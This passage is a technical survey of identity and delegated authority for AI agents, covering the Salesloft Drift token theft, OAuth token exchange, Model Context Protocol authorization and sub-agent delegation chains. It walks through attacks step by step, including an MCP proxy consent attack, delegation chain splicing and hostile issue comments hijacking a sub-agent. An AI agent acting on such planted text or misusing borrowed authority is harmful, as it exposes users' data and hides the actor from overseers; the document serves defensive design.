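According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and copied code from it. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export data from one Salesforce customer after another. Google told The Hacker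 News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of its case. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying how the records were organised and how many there were. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August.

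The attacker sent Salesforce valid tokens for a connection that each customer had approved, so they didn't need to mislead the chatbot, exploit a flaw in Salesforce or learn anyone's password. Of the five identities, only the credential was genuine. Drift's software wasn't running, no instance of it had made the requests, and the customers whose authority the attacker used hadn't asked for anything.

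Larsen and colleagues judged that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen records for Amazon keys, passwords and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in its support cases, where customers had pasted them. It found no sign of misuse but replaced them all.

Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that Zscaler's token was still active because the company planned to retire it at the end of August, and the attacker used it to take customer data. Okta, also a security company, was still using Drift, and the attacker tried a stolen token there too. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because Okta had configured Salesforce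 to accept the connection only from approved network addresses.

Restricting the IP addresses that can use a token is a rough substitute for binding the token to a key. It worked here because Drift published the addresses it used and the attacker connected from elsewhere. It would not stop an attacker who sends requests from inside the approved network. Mandiant has seen a credential thief do this from a victim's own cloud systems. Address restrictions also take a lot of manual work to set up, and CyberScoop reports that many companies skip them for that reason.

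Okta, which sells products that support DPoP, argues that DPoP would have prevented the replay of the stolen tokens. That is right if the thief gets the tokens but not the private keys. But the attacker was inside Drift's cloud environment and would probably have taken any private keys stored next to the tokens. If the keys had been in separate hardware, the attacker would have had to keep working from inside Drift's systems, which is slower and easier to notice.

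Short-lived access tokens might not have ended the attacker's access, because the attacker also took refresh tokens, which can be used to obtain new access tokens.

The cleanup was easier for OAuth tokens than for API keys. Salesloft invalidated the affected tokens by replacing the client keys it managed centrally. Customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to go to each outside service and revoke the key themselves.

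From late October 2025, attackers similarly stole and replayed tokens from Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce, as described in Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). *The modern attack chain* (2026), a security vendor's article in Help Net Security, finds the same pattern in later breaches at Vercel and Composio.

### NIST's advice and current practice

NIST treats most of this as an old problem that agents have made larger. Its post advises organisations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Credentials for an agent that exists for ten minutes shouldn't remain valid for months. NIST points to existing standards, chiefly SPIFFE and OAuth, with narrowly scoped tokens that are each valid at only one service. It says DPoP can mitigate many token thefts, and limiting the claim to "many"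 is appropriate given the access Drift's attacker had.

The advice is easier to follow inside a company than outside it. A shop that sells to the public has little control over its customers' agents, and may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using that customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is looking at ways to issue agents authenticators linked to their users, but NIST says that work is at an early stage.

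NIST has not yet turned the advice into detailed instructions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to build and document working examples with commercial products. The paper consists mostly of questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. By November, NIST had published a summary of the comments and was still taking feedback.

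Surveys suggest that practice is well behind the advice, though vendors fund much of this research. 1Password, which sells password and secret management and is building a credential broker, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 40% of the developers gave agents access to systems and secrets that persisted after the task ended. About a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. These figures are self-reported, and people may underreport habits they know are bad.

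The survey found that 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues quote both figures without describing the sample or giving the wording of the questions, so the figures are better evidence that key sharing is common than of its exact rate.

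## Establishing on whose behalf the agent acts

Even when a session holds the right key and a valid token, it may be unclear whose permissions it should use. Alice's assistant has only the tracker access she gave it, so it should use hers. The question is harder when an assistant has its own access, because it can then do things for a user that the user has no right to do.

### Speaking for someone

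In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) developed a theory of how to establish on whose behalf a program acts in a network of workstations. In their model, a guard in front of each file or device decides which requests to grant. They call any possible source of a request a principal, so principals include machines, groups, roles and encryption keys as well as people.

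Alice can't send anything to a computer directly. Her request arrives over a channel, such as a network connection or a key that signs messages, and the guard has to work back from the channel to her. It does so with a relation called "speaks for", written ⇒:

If K ⇒ Alice and K says s, then Alice says s.

Here K is a key and s is any statement, such as a request to read a file. The relation forms chains, so if K speaks for Alice, and Alice speaks for the finance group as a member, then K speaks for the finance group. Alice can also create the relation herself, because the guard accepts her statement that K speaks for her.

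This is too strong for an AI agent. If the session's key spoke for Alice, everything the session signed would count as her own request, including the closures that a stranger's comment caused. Lampson and colleagues have a compound principal for such cases, "B for A", which means B acting on behalf of A. If B|A stands for "B quoting A", setting it up takes two statements:

1. A says that B|A ⇒ (B for A). Alice states that the session may act for her when it quotes her.
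2. B|A says the same thing. The session accepts.

After that, a request that the session signs and attributes to Alice counts as coming from "the session for Alice". Her own statement in step 1 gives the attribution its authority. Without her statement, the attribution would prove little, since the session could misstate what she wants, either by mistake or deliberately.

An access list can then name the combination of machine, program and user. In the paper's main example, a user with the login bwl runs an accounting program on a workstation, and a file's access list has the entry "SRC-node as Accounting for bwl may read". This entry admits approved machines running the accounting program on bwl's behalf. If bwl ran some other program, the request wouldn't match.

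Lampson and colleagues insist on step 2 because a program that accepts a delegation adds its own authority to the user's, and they argue that it should never do this by accident.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about such an accident. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

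Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it had the compiler record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. Ordinary users couldn't write in SYSX, so the administrators gave the compiler a permission, the "home files license", to write in its own directory.

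The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the company's billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fall short. The compiler couldn't refuse all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX either, since some users might have legitimate access there. A check for the name BILL would protect that file but leave other sensitive ones exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the new permission.

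Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging file, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which permission to use for each. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose between the two. Some programs soon needed more than two sets of permissions, and other kinds of permission had nothing to do with files.

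Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to write to BILL would not have a capability for that file and so could not give one to the compiler.

An agent with its own accounts is in the same position as the compiler in "The Confused Deputy" and can misuse its authority without any prompt injection. The compiler overwrote a billing file because a user entered that file's name as the destination for debugging output. If anything, agents are more vulnerable, because the compiler's code at least fixed which output was statistics and which was debugging, whereas a model decides from text what to do next. If the model could also choose whose authority to use, the same text could influence that choice,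 so the harness should make it.

### Tokens for impersonation and delegation

OAuth has a standard for trading one token for another, and it can produce something close to "the session for Alice". Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two results. With impersonation, the tracker would receive a token like this:

```
{
  "aud": "https://tracker.example",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
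  "scope": "issues:write"
}
```

The "aud" (audience) field names the service that should accept the token, and "sub" names the subject, here Alice. As far as the tracker can tell, Alice sent the request. With delegation, the token has one more field:

```
{
  "aud": "https://tracker.example",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "issues:write",
  "act": { "sub": "https://platform.example/agents/sess-9f2c" }
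}
```

The "act" (actor) field identifies the party using Alice's authority. When one agent passes work to another, the field can also contain earlier actors, but the standard forbids services from basing access decisions on them.

Both tokens have the same scope. An impersonation token can be as narrow in scope and as short-lived as a delegation token, so a short list of permissions doesn't show which one a system uses.

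To get the second token, the session sends the authorization server a subject token that represents Alice and an actor token that represents itself. Without an actor token, the result is impersonation, because delegation requires one. Even with an actor token, the server may issue a token that doesn't name the actor, so a reviewer should check an issued token as well as the request. Alice's original token may also contain a "may_act" field that identifies who is eligible to act for her.

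Many systems leave out the actor and infer it from the client_id, which McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, calls implicit delegation. This can work inside one tightly controlled deployment, but not where several agents share one registration. The draft would make the actor explicit in several kinds of token. It also requires a field naming the authority that assigned the actor's identifier, so that agents from two companies that are both called "agent-7" aren't mistaken for the same agent. It doesn't specify how an authorization server identifies the actor. This is another individual draft, and the April version was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

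South argues for replacing impersonation with delegation, citing his earlier paper with Marro, Hardjono and others, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Delegation is hardest to introduce for agents that operate a web browser. They click the same buttons as the user in the user's logged-in account, and South considers it nearly impossible for the website to tell agent and user apart. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would have such agents sign their web requests. The signatures would authenticate the platform that runs the agent, but a website would still need other evidence of what the user had delegated.

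### A payroll assistant with two masters

Suppose a company's assistant prepares the monthly payroll report, using an account that can read every salary. The company then lets employees ask the assistant about their own pay. Bob, an engineer who is allowed to read only his own record, asks what Chen earns.

| Design | What the payroll server receives | What happens | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
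| The assistant's own account | sub: payroll-assistant | The server returns Chen's salary, and only the model's instructions keep it from Bob | The assistant read Chen's record |
| The same account, with the user's name in the tool call | sub: payroll-assistant, and "Bob" as an ordinary parameter | The server refuses if it checks the name and the name is right | The assistant, and whatever name it sent |
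| Impersonation | sub: Bob | The server refuses | Bob asked for Chen's record |
| Delegation | sub: Bob, act: this session | The server refuses, provided it applies Bob's limits | This session, acting for Bob, asked for Chen's record |

The first design leaks salaries for the same reason that Tymshare lost its billing data. The server checks only whether the assistant has permission to read Chen's record, and the assistant does. A system prompt that tells the assistant to discuss only the user's own pay will often work, but the company is then relying on a language model to control access to its payroll records.

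In the second design, the assistant says it is acting for Bob but provides no statement from Bob to confirm this. If the model fills in the name, Bob can claim to be the head of personnel, and the model might believe him. It is better for the harness to fill in the name from Bob's login, though anyone who takes over the harness could still enter any name.

Impersonation does protect Chen's salary, but the log attributes the assistant's mistakes to Bob, and the server can't apply stricter rules to the assistant than to Bob himself. Delegation avoids both problems, though the token doesn't determine how the server combines the two parties' permissions. A server that granted access to whatever either Bob or the assistant could read would leak the salary again.

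The assistant still needs its broad account for the monthly report. The harness can give each of the two jobs its own session and credential, so that Bob's session never has access to the report's account. This is close to Hardy's capability solution, because Bob's session can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. Separate sessions also keep the salaries in the report out of Bob's conversation.

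### What the user agreed to

Bob's name in a token establishes whose permissions the agent is using, but not that Bob agreed to anything. A reviewer has to check separately whether he did, and can use Alice's request to decide what to ask.

| Question | In Alice's request |
|---|---|
| Who consented? | Alice, on the authorization server's approval page |
| To what? | Reading projects and writing issues, although the task she had in mind was triage |
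| For how long? | Thirty minutes for each token, and longer if the platform can renew it |
| For the whole application or one instance? | The whole application |

At a company, an administrator may consent instead of the user. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, moves consent from the user to the company's identity provider, the service that handles employee logins. SlashID, an identity security vendor, reports that the extension became stable in June 2026. This arrangement is reasonable for work systems, where the data belongs to the employer, but an employee's name may then appear in tokens issued under a policy the employee has never read.

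Limiting an agent's permissions to its task is harder. An agent allowed to write issues can also rewrite every issue in the project. Asking Alice to approve each change would be more precise, but an agent can make far too many calls for anyone to approve individually. South describes an agent that is told to shift an advertising budget towards whatever gets the most clicks and might make hundreds of calls in a few seconds.

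South suggests setting limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, and asking a person only about unusual requests. He also suggests letting the user approve a sentence like "Book my travel for the upcoming conference", which software then translates into specific permissions. Fixed rules would enforce those permissions even if the agent later misread the instruction. But the translation could be wrong, and the user would have approved only the sentence. I would want the approval page to list the main limits from the translation, such as the total price and the dates.

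Consent can also last longer than the user expects. In the system Lampson and colleagues built, a delegation lasted about thirty minutes, and the workstation discarded the key needed to renew it when the user logged out. With OAuth, a platform that holds a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens after Alice closes her laptop, so the reviewer should ask when renewal stops as well as when the current token expires.

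McGuinness points out that the usual OAuth approval flow has no general way to request access for an actor other than the registered client. Alice's approval could therefore also cover a session she never started. That is probably acceptable for issue triage, but for payments the authorization server should ask for approval of the particular task and tie the resulting token to the session doing it.

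### Consent and forwarding in the Model Context Protocol

Treating one consent as if it covered every client has led to a modern confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on proxies, which are MCP servers that connect agents to another company's service. The proxy has one fixed client_id at the outside service and uses it for all of the proxy's own clients. The attack goes like this:

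1. Alice connects her assistant through the proxy and approves access at the outside service. The service's authorization server leaves a cookie in her browser recording that she approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address of their own as the place to send authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends Alice a link that starts the approval process for this new client, and she clicks on it.
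4. The outside authorization server recognises the proxy's client_id, finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker trades it for a token and can now use the outside service as Alice.

Alice consented in step 1, but only for her own assistant. The outside service couldn't tell the two clients apart because both appeared under the proxy's client_id.

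The proxy can tell the clients apart, so the protocol requires it to record which clients each user has approved and to check that record before sending anyone to the outside service. The proxy's own approval page must name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the tokens. That address must match the registered one exactly. The protocol has deprecated the open registration used in step 2, but proxies that still support it remain vulnerable to the attack.

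An agent must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass the agent's token on to another service. To call another service, the server must get a separate token from that service's authorization server.

Without these rules, someone who stole a token for one service could try it at others. When a server forwards a token, the receiving service's logs may also show the request coming from somewhere other than that server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July 2026 revision of the protocol as turning the lessons of such failures into requirements.

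The leaky payroll design would satisfy the forwarding rules. An MCP server could accept Bob's token, confirm that he obtained it for this server, and then call the payroll system with a separate token for its own account, which can see all payroll records. Each token would go only to the service it was meant for, but Bob would still get Chen's salary. To prevent this, the server has to use a payroll token with Bob as its subject, which it could get by exchanging the token it received. South notes that the protocol had not fully standardised how a server authenticates to the systems behind it, and that many servers use custom code to do so.

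A server can make a similar mistake with stored data. The protocol no longer has sessions of its own, so a server that needs to remember a shopping cart gives the agent an identifier to send back with later requests. The server must not treat knowledge of the identifier as proof of who is asking. The protocol recommends storing the cart under the user's identity from the verified token, so that someone else who guesses the identifier cannot access the cart.

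Authorization remains optional in the Model Context Protocol. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the agent are supposed to take their credentials from the local environment instead. If those credentials are the user's own, requests to the services behind the servers will identify only the user, so the agent is again impersonating the user.

### Agents that run when nobody is there

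Lampson and colleagues recognised that some jobs have to continue after the user logs out. They suggested a central service that would renew the credentials of whichever jobs the user chose, but said they hadn't worked out the details. OAuth refresh tokens now serve roughly the same purpose. Jones and colleagues allow an authorization server to issue a refresh token during a token exchange if the client needs access while the user is away, and ask deployments to document when the server does so.

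The designer has to decide whom a scheduled job works for. Suppose the assistant triages issues every night. If Alice set this up for her own convenience, she is the principal, and the job should lose its access when she leaves the project. If the team depends on it, the company is the principal. The token's subject should then be the agent, with permissions the team has assigned to the agent. Teams often run a shared job under the account of whoever created it, which works until that person leaves the team. The job then either breaks or keeps running with the authority of someone no longer involved with it.

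Some jobs need a person's decision partway through. South's example is an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits, and finds a signing bonus above the normal limit. He recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an existing standard that lets the agent request approval through a separate channel. The authorization server sends the right manager a description of the request, for instance on their phone. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with other tasks, such as ordering the laptop. The approval comes from someone other than the person who started the job, so the record should name both.

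### One agent serving several people

South reports that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a group. If the finance chief's agent uses the finance chief's token to answer Bob's question in a shared channel, the principal is the finance chief instead of Bob. The harness should get a token for whoever asked and also check who will read the reply.

A group can also be the principal, but then someone must define how it gives instructions. In Lampson and colleagues' theory, every member speaks for the group, so one message from any member is enough. They acknowledge that this is the simplest of several possible meanings, and give the example of the US Congress, where speaking for the group takes a majority of both houses. A support team could reasonably use the simple rule to let any member ask its agent to look up a ticket.

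The company may want two people to approve a large payment. The theory also has a compound principal for this, written A ∧ B, which makes a request only if both A and B make it. A token's subject field has no standard way to express a joint request. The payment service could instead collect both approvals itself before releasing the money, so that the agent never has to vouch for either person.

### When the operator and the user disagree

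An agent may receive conflicting instructions from the operator, who writes the system prompt, and the user, who types the requests. Both have some claim to direct it. Suppose a shop's support agent is allowed to refund up to €50, and a customer asks for €200. The refund would come out of the shop's money, so the shop is the principal for refunds, and the customer is a user making a request of it. If the agent looks up the customer's order history, it may be using the customer's own right to see those orders, in which case the customer is the principal for that call.

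To determine on whose behalf an agent acts, it is better to look at whose permission the action uses than at who typed the instruction. This has to be settled for each tool, because a single conversation may include calls that use different parties' permissions.

For Alice's assistant, the platform is the operator and Alice is the principal. The platform may decide that its assistant never deletes issues, even if Alice asks it to and her token would allow it. This fits Lampson and colleagues' requirement that both sides consent to a delegation, since the platform doesn't consent to its assistant doing that task. By the same reasoning, the platform can't use her access for purposes she hasn't agreed to, such as collecting her company's bug reports for its own market research.

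The tracker cannot enforce that last limit. A token with permission to read projects works the same whether the assistant is triaging issues or copying them for the platform, and the log entry names Alice either way. Delegation tokens also don't help with conflicts that involve no access, such as an instruction to recommend the platform's paid products when Alice asks for advice. She can rely only on her contract with the platform, or on an assistant whose operator has nothing to sell her.

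## Following authority through sub-agents

Suppose issue 4711 has 300 comments, and Alice's assistant starts a second agent to summarise them. Some comments refer to crash reports, so the second agent has to fetch those too. Alice's company keeps them with a crash-reporting service that another company runs. Alice has let the assistant use both the issue tracker and the crash-reporting service, but neither she nor the crash-reporting company knows about the second agent.

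McGuinness continues the tracker example with a sub-agent of this kind, session sess-a114, which runs a smaller model called scout 2.0. With the crash service added, the five identities change as follows.

| Identity | Assistant calls the tracker | Sub-agent calls the tracker | Sub-agent calls the crash service | Crash service's front end queries its own database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Assistant on atlas 7.3 | Summariser on scout 2.0 | Summariser on scout 2.0 | An ordinary program |
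| Instance | sess-9f2c | sess-a114 | sess-a114 | One process of that program |
| Context | Alice's message and the issues read so far | A task description from sess-9f2c, then the thread | The same, plus any crash reports | The request for one report |
| Credential | A token for sess-9f2c's key | A new token for sess-a114's key | A token from the other company's server | A token for the front end's key |
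| Principal | Alice | Alice | Alice | Alice |

Alice has to stay the principal throughout, because her permissions determine which issues and reports anyone in the chain may read. The rest can change, but the system has to keep a record of which sessions passed her authority along, because investigators will want to know. It also has to keep the labels on text. The sub-agent's session is new, but it starts with untrusted text because sess-9f2c wrote the task description after reading strangers' comments.

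### Reusing the parent's token

The easiest way to give the sub-agent access is to let it use its parent's token. If the token is sender-constrained, the platform has to share the private key as well, which isn't hard when it runs both sessions.

The tracker then can't distinguish the two, which is the same problem a pool identifier causes. The summariser only needs to read, but it can now close issues, and it is about to read 300 comments from strangers. If one of those comments hijacks it, the log will show the damage under sess-9f2c.

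### Exchanging it for a new one

Token exchange avoids this by giving the sub-agent a token of its own:

1. The platform starts sess-a114 with a fresh key and a signed statement of which session it is.
2. The sub-agent sends the authorization server its parent's token as the subject token and its own statement as the actor token. It asks for read access only.
3. The server checks both, and checks whether its policy lets this session act for Alice.
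4. The server issues a token for the new key. Alice is still the subject, the sub-agent becomes the actor, and the assistant moves one level down.

With shortened identifiers, the new token looks like this:

```
{
  "aud": "tracker",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "issues:read comments:read crashes:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sess-a114",
    "act": { "sub": "sess-9f2c" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the current actor, and each nested one identifies an earlier actor. The tracker does not need the crash permission, but the sub-agent needs it for its next exchange.

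Under McGuinness's profile, the server may add an instance as an actor only if that instance presented its own signed statement. A hijacked session can't conceal its involvement by acting through a sub-agent, because its entry stays in every token further down the chain. McGuinness's separate actor profile limits chains to five levels and requires servers to reject longer chains rather than trim them.

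### Whether earlier actors count

The tracker can read sess-9f2c in the sub-agent's token, but "OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" (Jones et al.) allows it to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, such as sess-9f2c, are "informational only".

Suppose the tracker has blocked sess-9f2c for closing the wrong issues. If sess-a114 then arrives with a valid token, the rule doesn't let the tracker refuse that session merely because sess-9f2c started it. The block has to reach the authorization server, which can then refuse to exchange sess-9f2c's token. Tokens the server issued before the block will keep working unless someone revokes them.

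The rule also requires every restriction to appear where later services are allowed to check. If the assistant may read only public issues, the server must write that limit into the sub-agent's scope, since the tracker can't infer it from the assistant's name.

This makes sense because the tracker has authenticated the sub-agent but not the assistant, whose name appears only because the server put it there. If naming a trusted actor earlier in the chain could widen access, attackers would try to get such names into their tokens. Letting an earlier actor narrow access seems less harmful, and McGuinness's actor profile lets services use earlier actors as extra inputs under local policy. That permission conflicts with the wording of the standard, so an operator who wants a block on an agent to cover its sub-agents should enforce it at the exchange, where the two documents don't conflict.

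### Narrowing at each step

Attenuation means that each recipient gets no more authority than the giver had. For Alice's job, the permission sets could be:

P₀ (assistant) = {read issues, read comments, read crash reports, add comments, change labels, close issues}

P₁ (sub-agent) = {read issues, read comments, read crash reports}

P₂ (token for the crash service) = {read crash reports}

Each set is contained in the one before it (P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀). A hostile comment in the thread can still distort the summary, but it can't make the sub-agent close an issue.

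Token exchange doesn't guarantee attenuation. Jones and colleagues say a server might issue a narrower token, but leave the decision to the server's policy. The March 2026 text of McGuinness's actor profile is stricter, but it limits the new token only to what the subject originally authorized. For Alice that is P₀, so a server could follow the rule and still give the sub-agent's own helper permission to close issues. To ensure attenuation, the operator has to configure the server to limit each new token to the scope of the token presented.

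Attenuation also limits each recipient's use of authority, but not their combined use. An agent with a €5 budget can start ten sub-agents with €5 each, and every grant passes the subset test. Enforcing the overall budget requires a running total, which a token can't keep by itself.

### Restrictions that a holder cannot remove

In token exchange the authorization server does the narrowing, so it has to be reachable at every hop. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow alone. It relies on HMAC, a keyed hash function: anyone with the key can compute the output, but nobody can work back from the output to the key. If the tracker has a secret key K, it works like this:

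s₀ = HMAC(K, "Alice's assistant")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "issue 4711 only")

The macaroon consists of the readable text and the latest value. The tracker gives the assistant a macaroon with s₀. The assistant adds "read only", computes s₁ and passes on the text with s₁ in place of s₀. The sub-agent can add "issue 4711 only" and compute s₂ in the same way, without contacting anyone. Whoever receives the macaroon with s₂ can add further restrictions but can't delete one, because removing the last line would require s₁, which can't be worked out from s₂. The tracker recomputes the whole series from K and grants a request only if it meets every restriction.

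This protects only against people who receive the narrowed version. If the assistant carelessly passes on s₀, the sub-agent has everything.

Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that any service that verifies a macaroon needs the secret key, and could therefore forge one. This is harmless when the tracker checks its own macaroons, but it makes them a poor choice for the crash service, because the tracker would have to share its key K with another company.

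AIP (Agent Identity Protocol) uses public-key signatures instead, through an existing token format called Biscuit. In Prakash's example, a person's system signs a first block that allows searching and email, with a budget of 500 cents, at most three delegations and a lifetime of 30 minutes. An orchestrating agent appends a block that allows only searching, with a budget of 100 cents, and states the purpose. The search service looks up the first signer's public key, verifies every signature and rejects the token if any block allows more than its parent block. The budgets have the limitation described above, and Prakash leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents.

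AIP's measured overhead is small. It added 0.22 milliseconds to a tool call on one machine, and 2.35 milliseconds to a two-agent task that spent nearly all of its 2.7 seconds waiting for the language model. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token.

Prakash also reports that AIP rejected all 600 attacks. These were six attacks, such as widening the scope or presenting an expired token, each repeated 100 times, so the result shows that the code applies its rules consistently. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two, exceeding the delegation limit and leaving the purpose blank, break rules that AIP introduced and ordinary tokens don't have. AIP doesn't stop someone from replaying a stolen token before it expires.

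Prakash's case against token exchange is partly mistaken, because the paper states that an exchanged token has no record of the original chain, when nested "act" fields record it. The better objection is that earlier actors don't sign that record. The crash service can check that the last server signed the token, but it has to trust that server about every actor before the current one.

### Into another company's systems

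The crash-reporting company has its own authorization server and won't accept tokens from the tracker's. The IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026), a draft standard, connects the two:

1. The sub-agent exchanges its token at its own authorization server for a grant, a signed statement addressed to the crash company's server.
2. It presents the grant to that server.
3. The crash company's server checks the grant and issues a token of its own, which the sub-agent uses to fetch the reports.

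When a chain passes through more companies, the same steps are repeated at each boundary. The crash company has to decide beforehand to trust the first server, and the permissions need translating. "Read crash reports" may be one permission in the first company's system and four in the second's, so someone has to decide which of the four count as a subset.

A common shortcut is for the platform to open one account with the crash company and have every sub-agent use it. The crash company's tokens then have the platform instead of Alice as their subject, so the service returns reports that Alice can't open. The payroll assistant leaked data in the same way, but this leak is harder to notice because it crosses a company boundary. The tracker's log contains Alice's name and the crash service's log contains the platform's, so an investigator has to match the entries by time.

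Under McGuinness's actor profile, a server may translate Alice's identifier into its own naming system, for instance from an email address to a customer number, but the result must still refer to Alice. The server also must not silently drop the actors. If it passes on earlier actors, it must validate them first, because otherwise it would be signing names that nobody checked.

Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it elsewhere. If the sub-agent pastes part of the thread into its query to the crash service, it discloses Alice's tracker data to another company, which none of the sets above authorizes.

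Inside the crash company, the front end has to query a database. The sub-agent's token is for the front end, so instead of forwarding it, the front end can get a transaction token, a short-lived token for one piece of work within one company's systems. Transaction tokens identify the original user and the program that requested the token, and include a transaction number that stays the same across services. Each service that passes the work on gets a replacement token for its own key. McGuinness's profile adds the nested actors, so the token could show the front end acting for sess-a114, which acts for sess-9f2c, which acts for Alice. The token in McGuinness's example lasts 100 seconds.

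Transaction tokens work only inside one trust domain. Prakash objects that they have no rules for narrowing authority. The token service can narrow authority through the scope it sets for each transaction, but a recipient cannot check whether it did.

The SAGA system (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the other company offers an agent instead of an ordinary service. According to *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), SAGA users register their agents with a central Provider and set a contact policy that determines who may contact each agent and for how long. The calling agent gets a one-time key from the Provider and uses it with the receiving agent to compute an access control token. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, after which the caller must go back to the Provider.

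Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with several models and with agents in different locations, and report minimal overhead and no loss in task performance. SAGA lets the receiving agent's owner control who can contact it, which the OAuth designs mostly leave to company policy. But permission to contact an agent doesn't determine which of Alice's reports the caller may read. SAGA also depends on the Provider being honest, because the Provider both keeps the registry and enforces the policy.

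### Chains that never happened

An authorization server checks the subject token and the actor token separately. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up from February 2026, argues that an attacker can therefore combine tokens from unrelated jobs.

In one of its scenarios, an oncologist's notes agent normally passes work to an agent that fetches lab results. Separately, a radiologist's agent uses a report generator. An attacker who controls the notes agent sends the server the oncologist's token with the report generator's credential. Both are genuine, so the server issues a valid token that lets the report generator act for the oncologist. The report generator can now read cancer patients' records, although nobody assigned it that task.

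The write-up argues from the text of the standard and reports no test against a running server. Its author used AI tools for the analysis and for checking it. The attack works only if the server allows the exchange, and the standard lets servers refuse one for policy reasons. Some servers would plausibly allow it. The write-up cites a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, in which a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer they came from.

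Key binding helps if the attacker stole the second credential, because under McGuinness's scheme a copied statement is useless without the key. It doesn't help if the report generator cooperates with the attacker, because the report generator can sign with its own key. In that case the recorded chain is arguably accurate, since the notes agent did hand over the oncologist's authority, but nobody had allowed it to.

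The defence against cooperating agents is a rule about who may act for whom. The "may_act" field can set this rule by listing the permitted actors in the oncologist's token, so that the server refuses any others. The list doesn't help if the attacker controls an actor on it.

Several drafts would have actors sign the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) distinguishes chains that a server only declares from chains that a recipient can verify, and allows either kind to disclose only some of the actors. In another IETF draft, each actor signs its own hop and the target it authorized, and a hash links each signature to the one before. These signatures would make it hard for a server to invent an earlier hop, but two cooperating agents could still sign a hop that Alice never wanted.

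### When two people share a sub-agent

So far each agent has had one parent. Now suppose the platform runs one long-lived summariser that Alice's and Bob's assistants both use, and the summariser uses a report reader at the crash company. If Alice's assistant withdraws its delegation, should the summariser lose its access?

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, answer that it should keep access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains valid. They draw the agents as points and the delegations as arrows, starting from trusted roots. If G is the whole graph, reach(G) is the set of agents that some unbroken chain of arrows connects to a root. Withdrawing the delegation e removes access from exactly these agents:

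lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The backslash means "except for". Bob's chain still reaches the summariser and the report reader, so withdrawing Alice's delegation removes nobody.

Two simpler methods get such cases wrong. One revokes the summariser and everything below it, which interrupts Bob's work. The other revokes only the agents that the withdrawing company can see. If Bob had no assistant, this second method would revoke the summariser but not the report reader at the crash company, even though the reader's only authority came through Alice.

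Withdrawals that happen together need one joint calculation. If Alice and Bob both withdraw and the system checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, it finds an alternative chain both times and revokes nobody. In random graphs, combining separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

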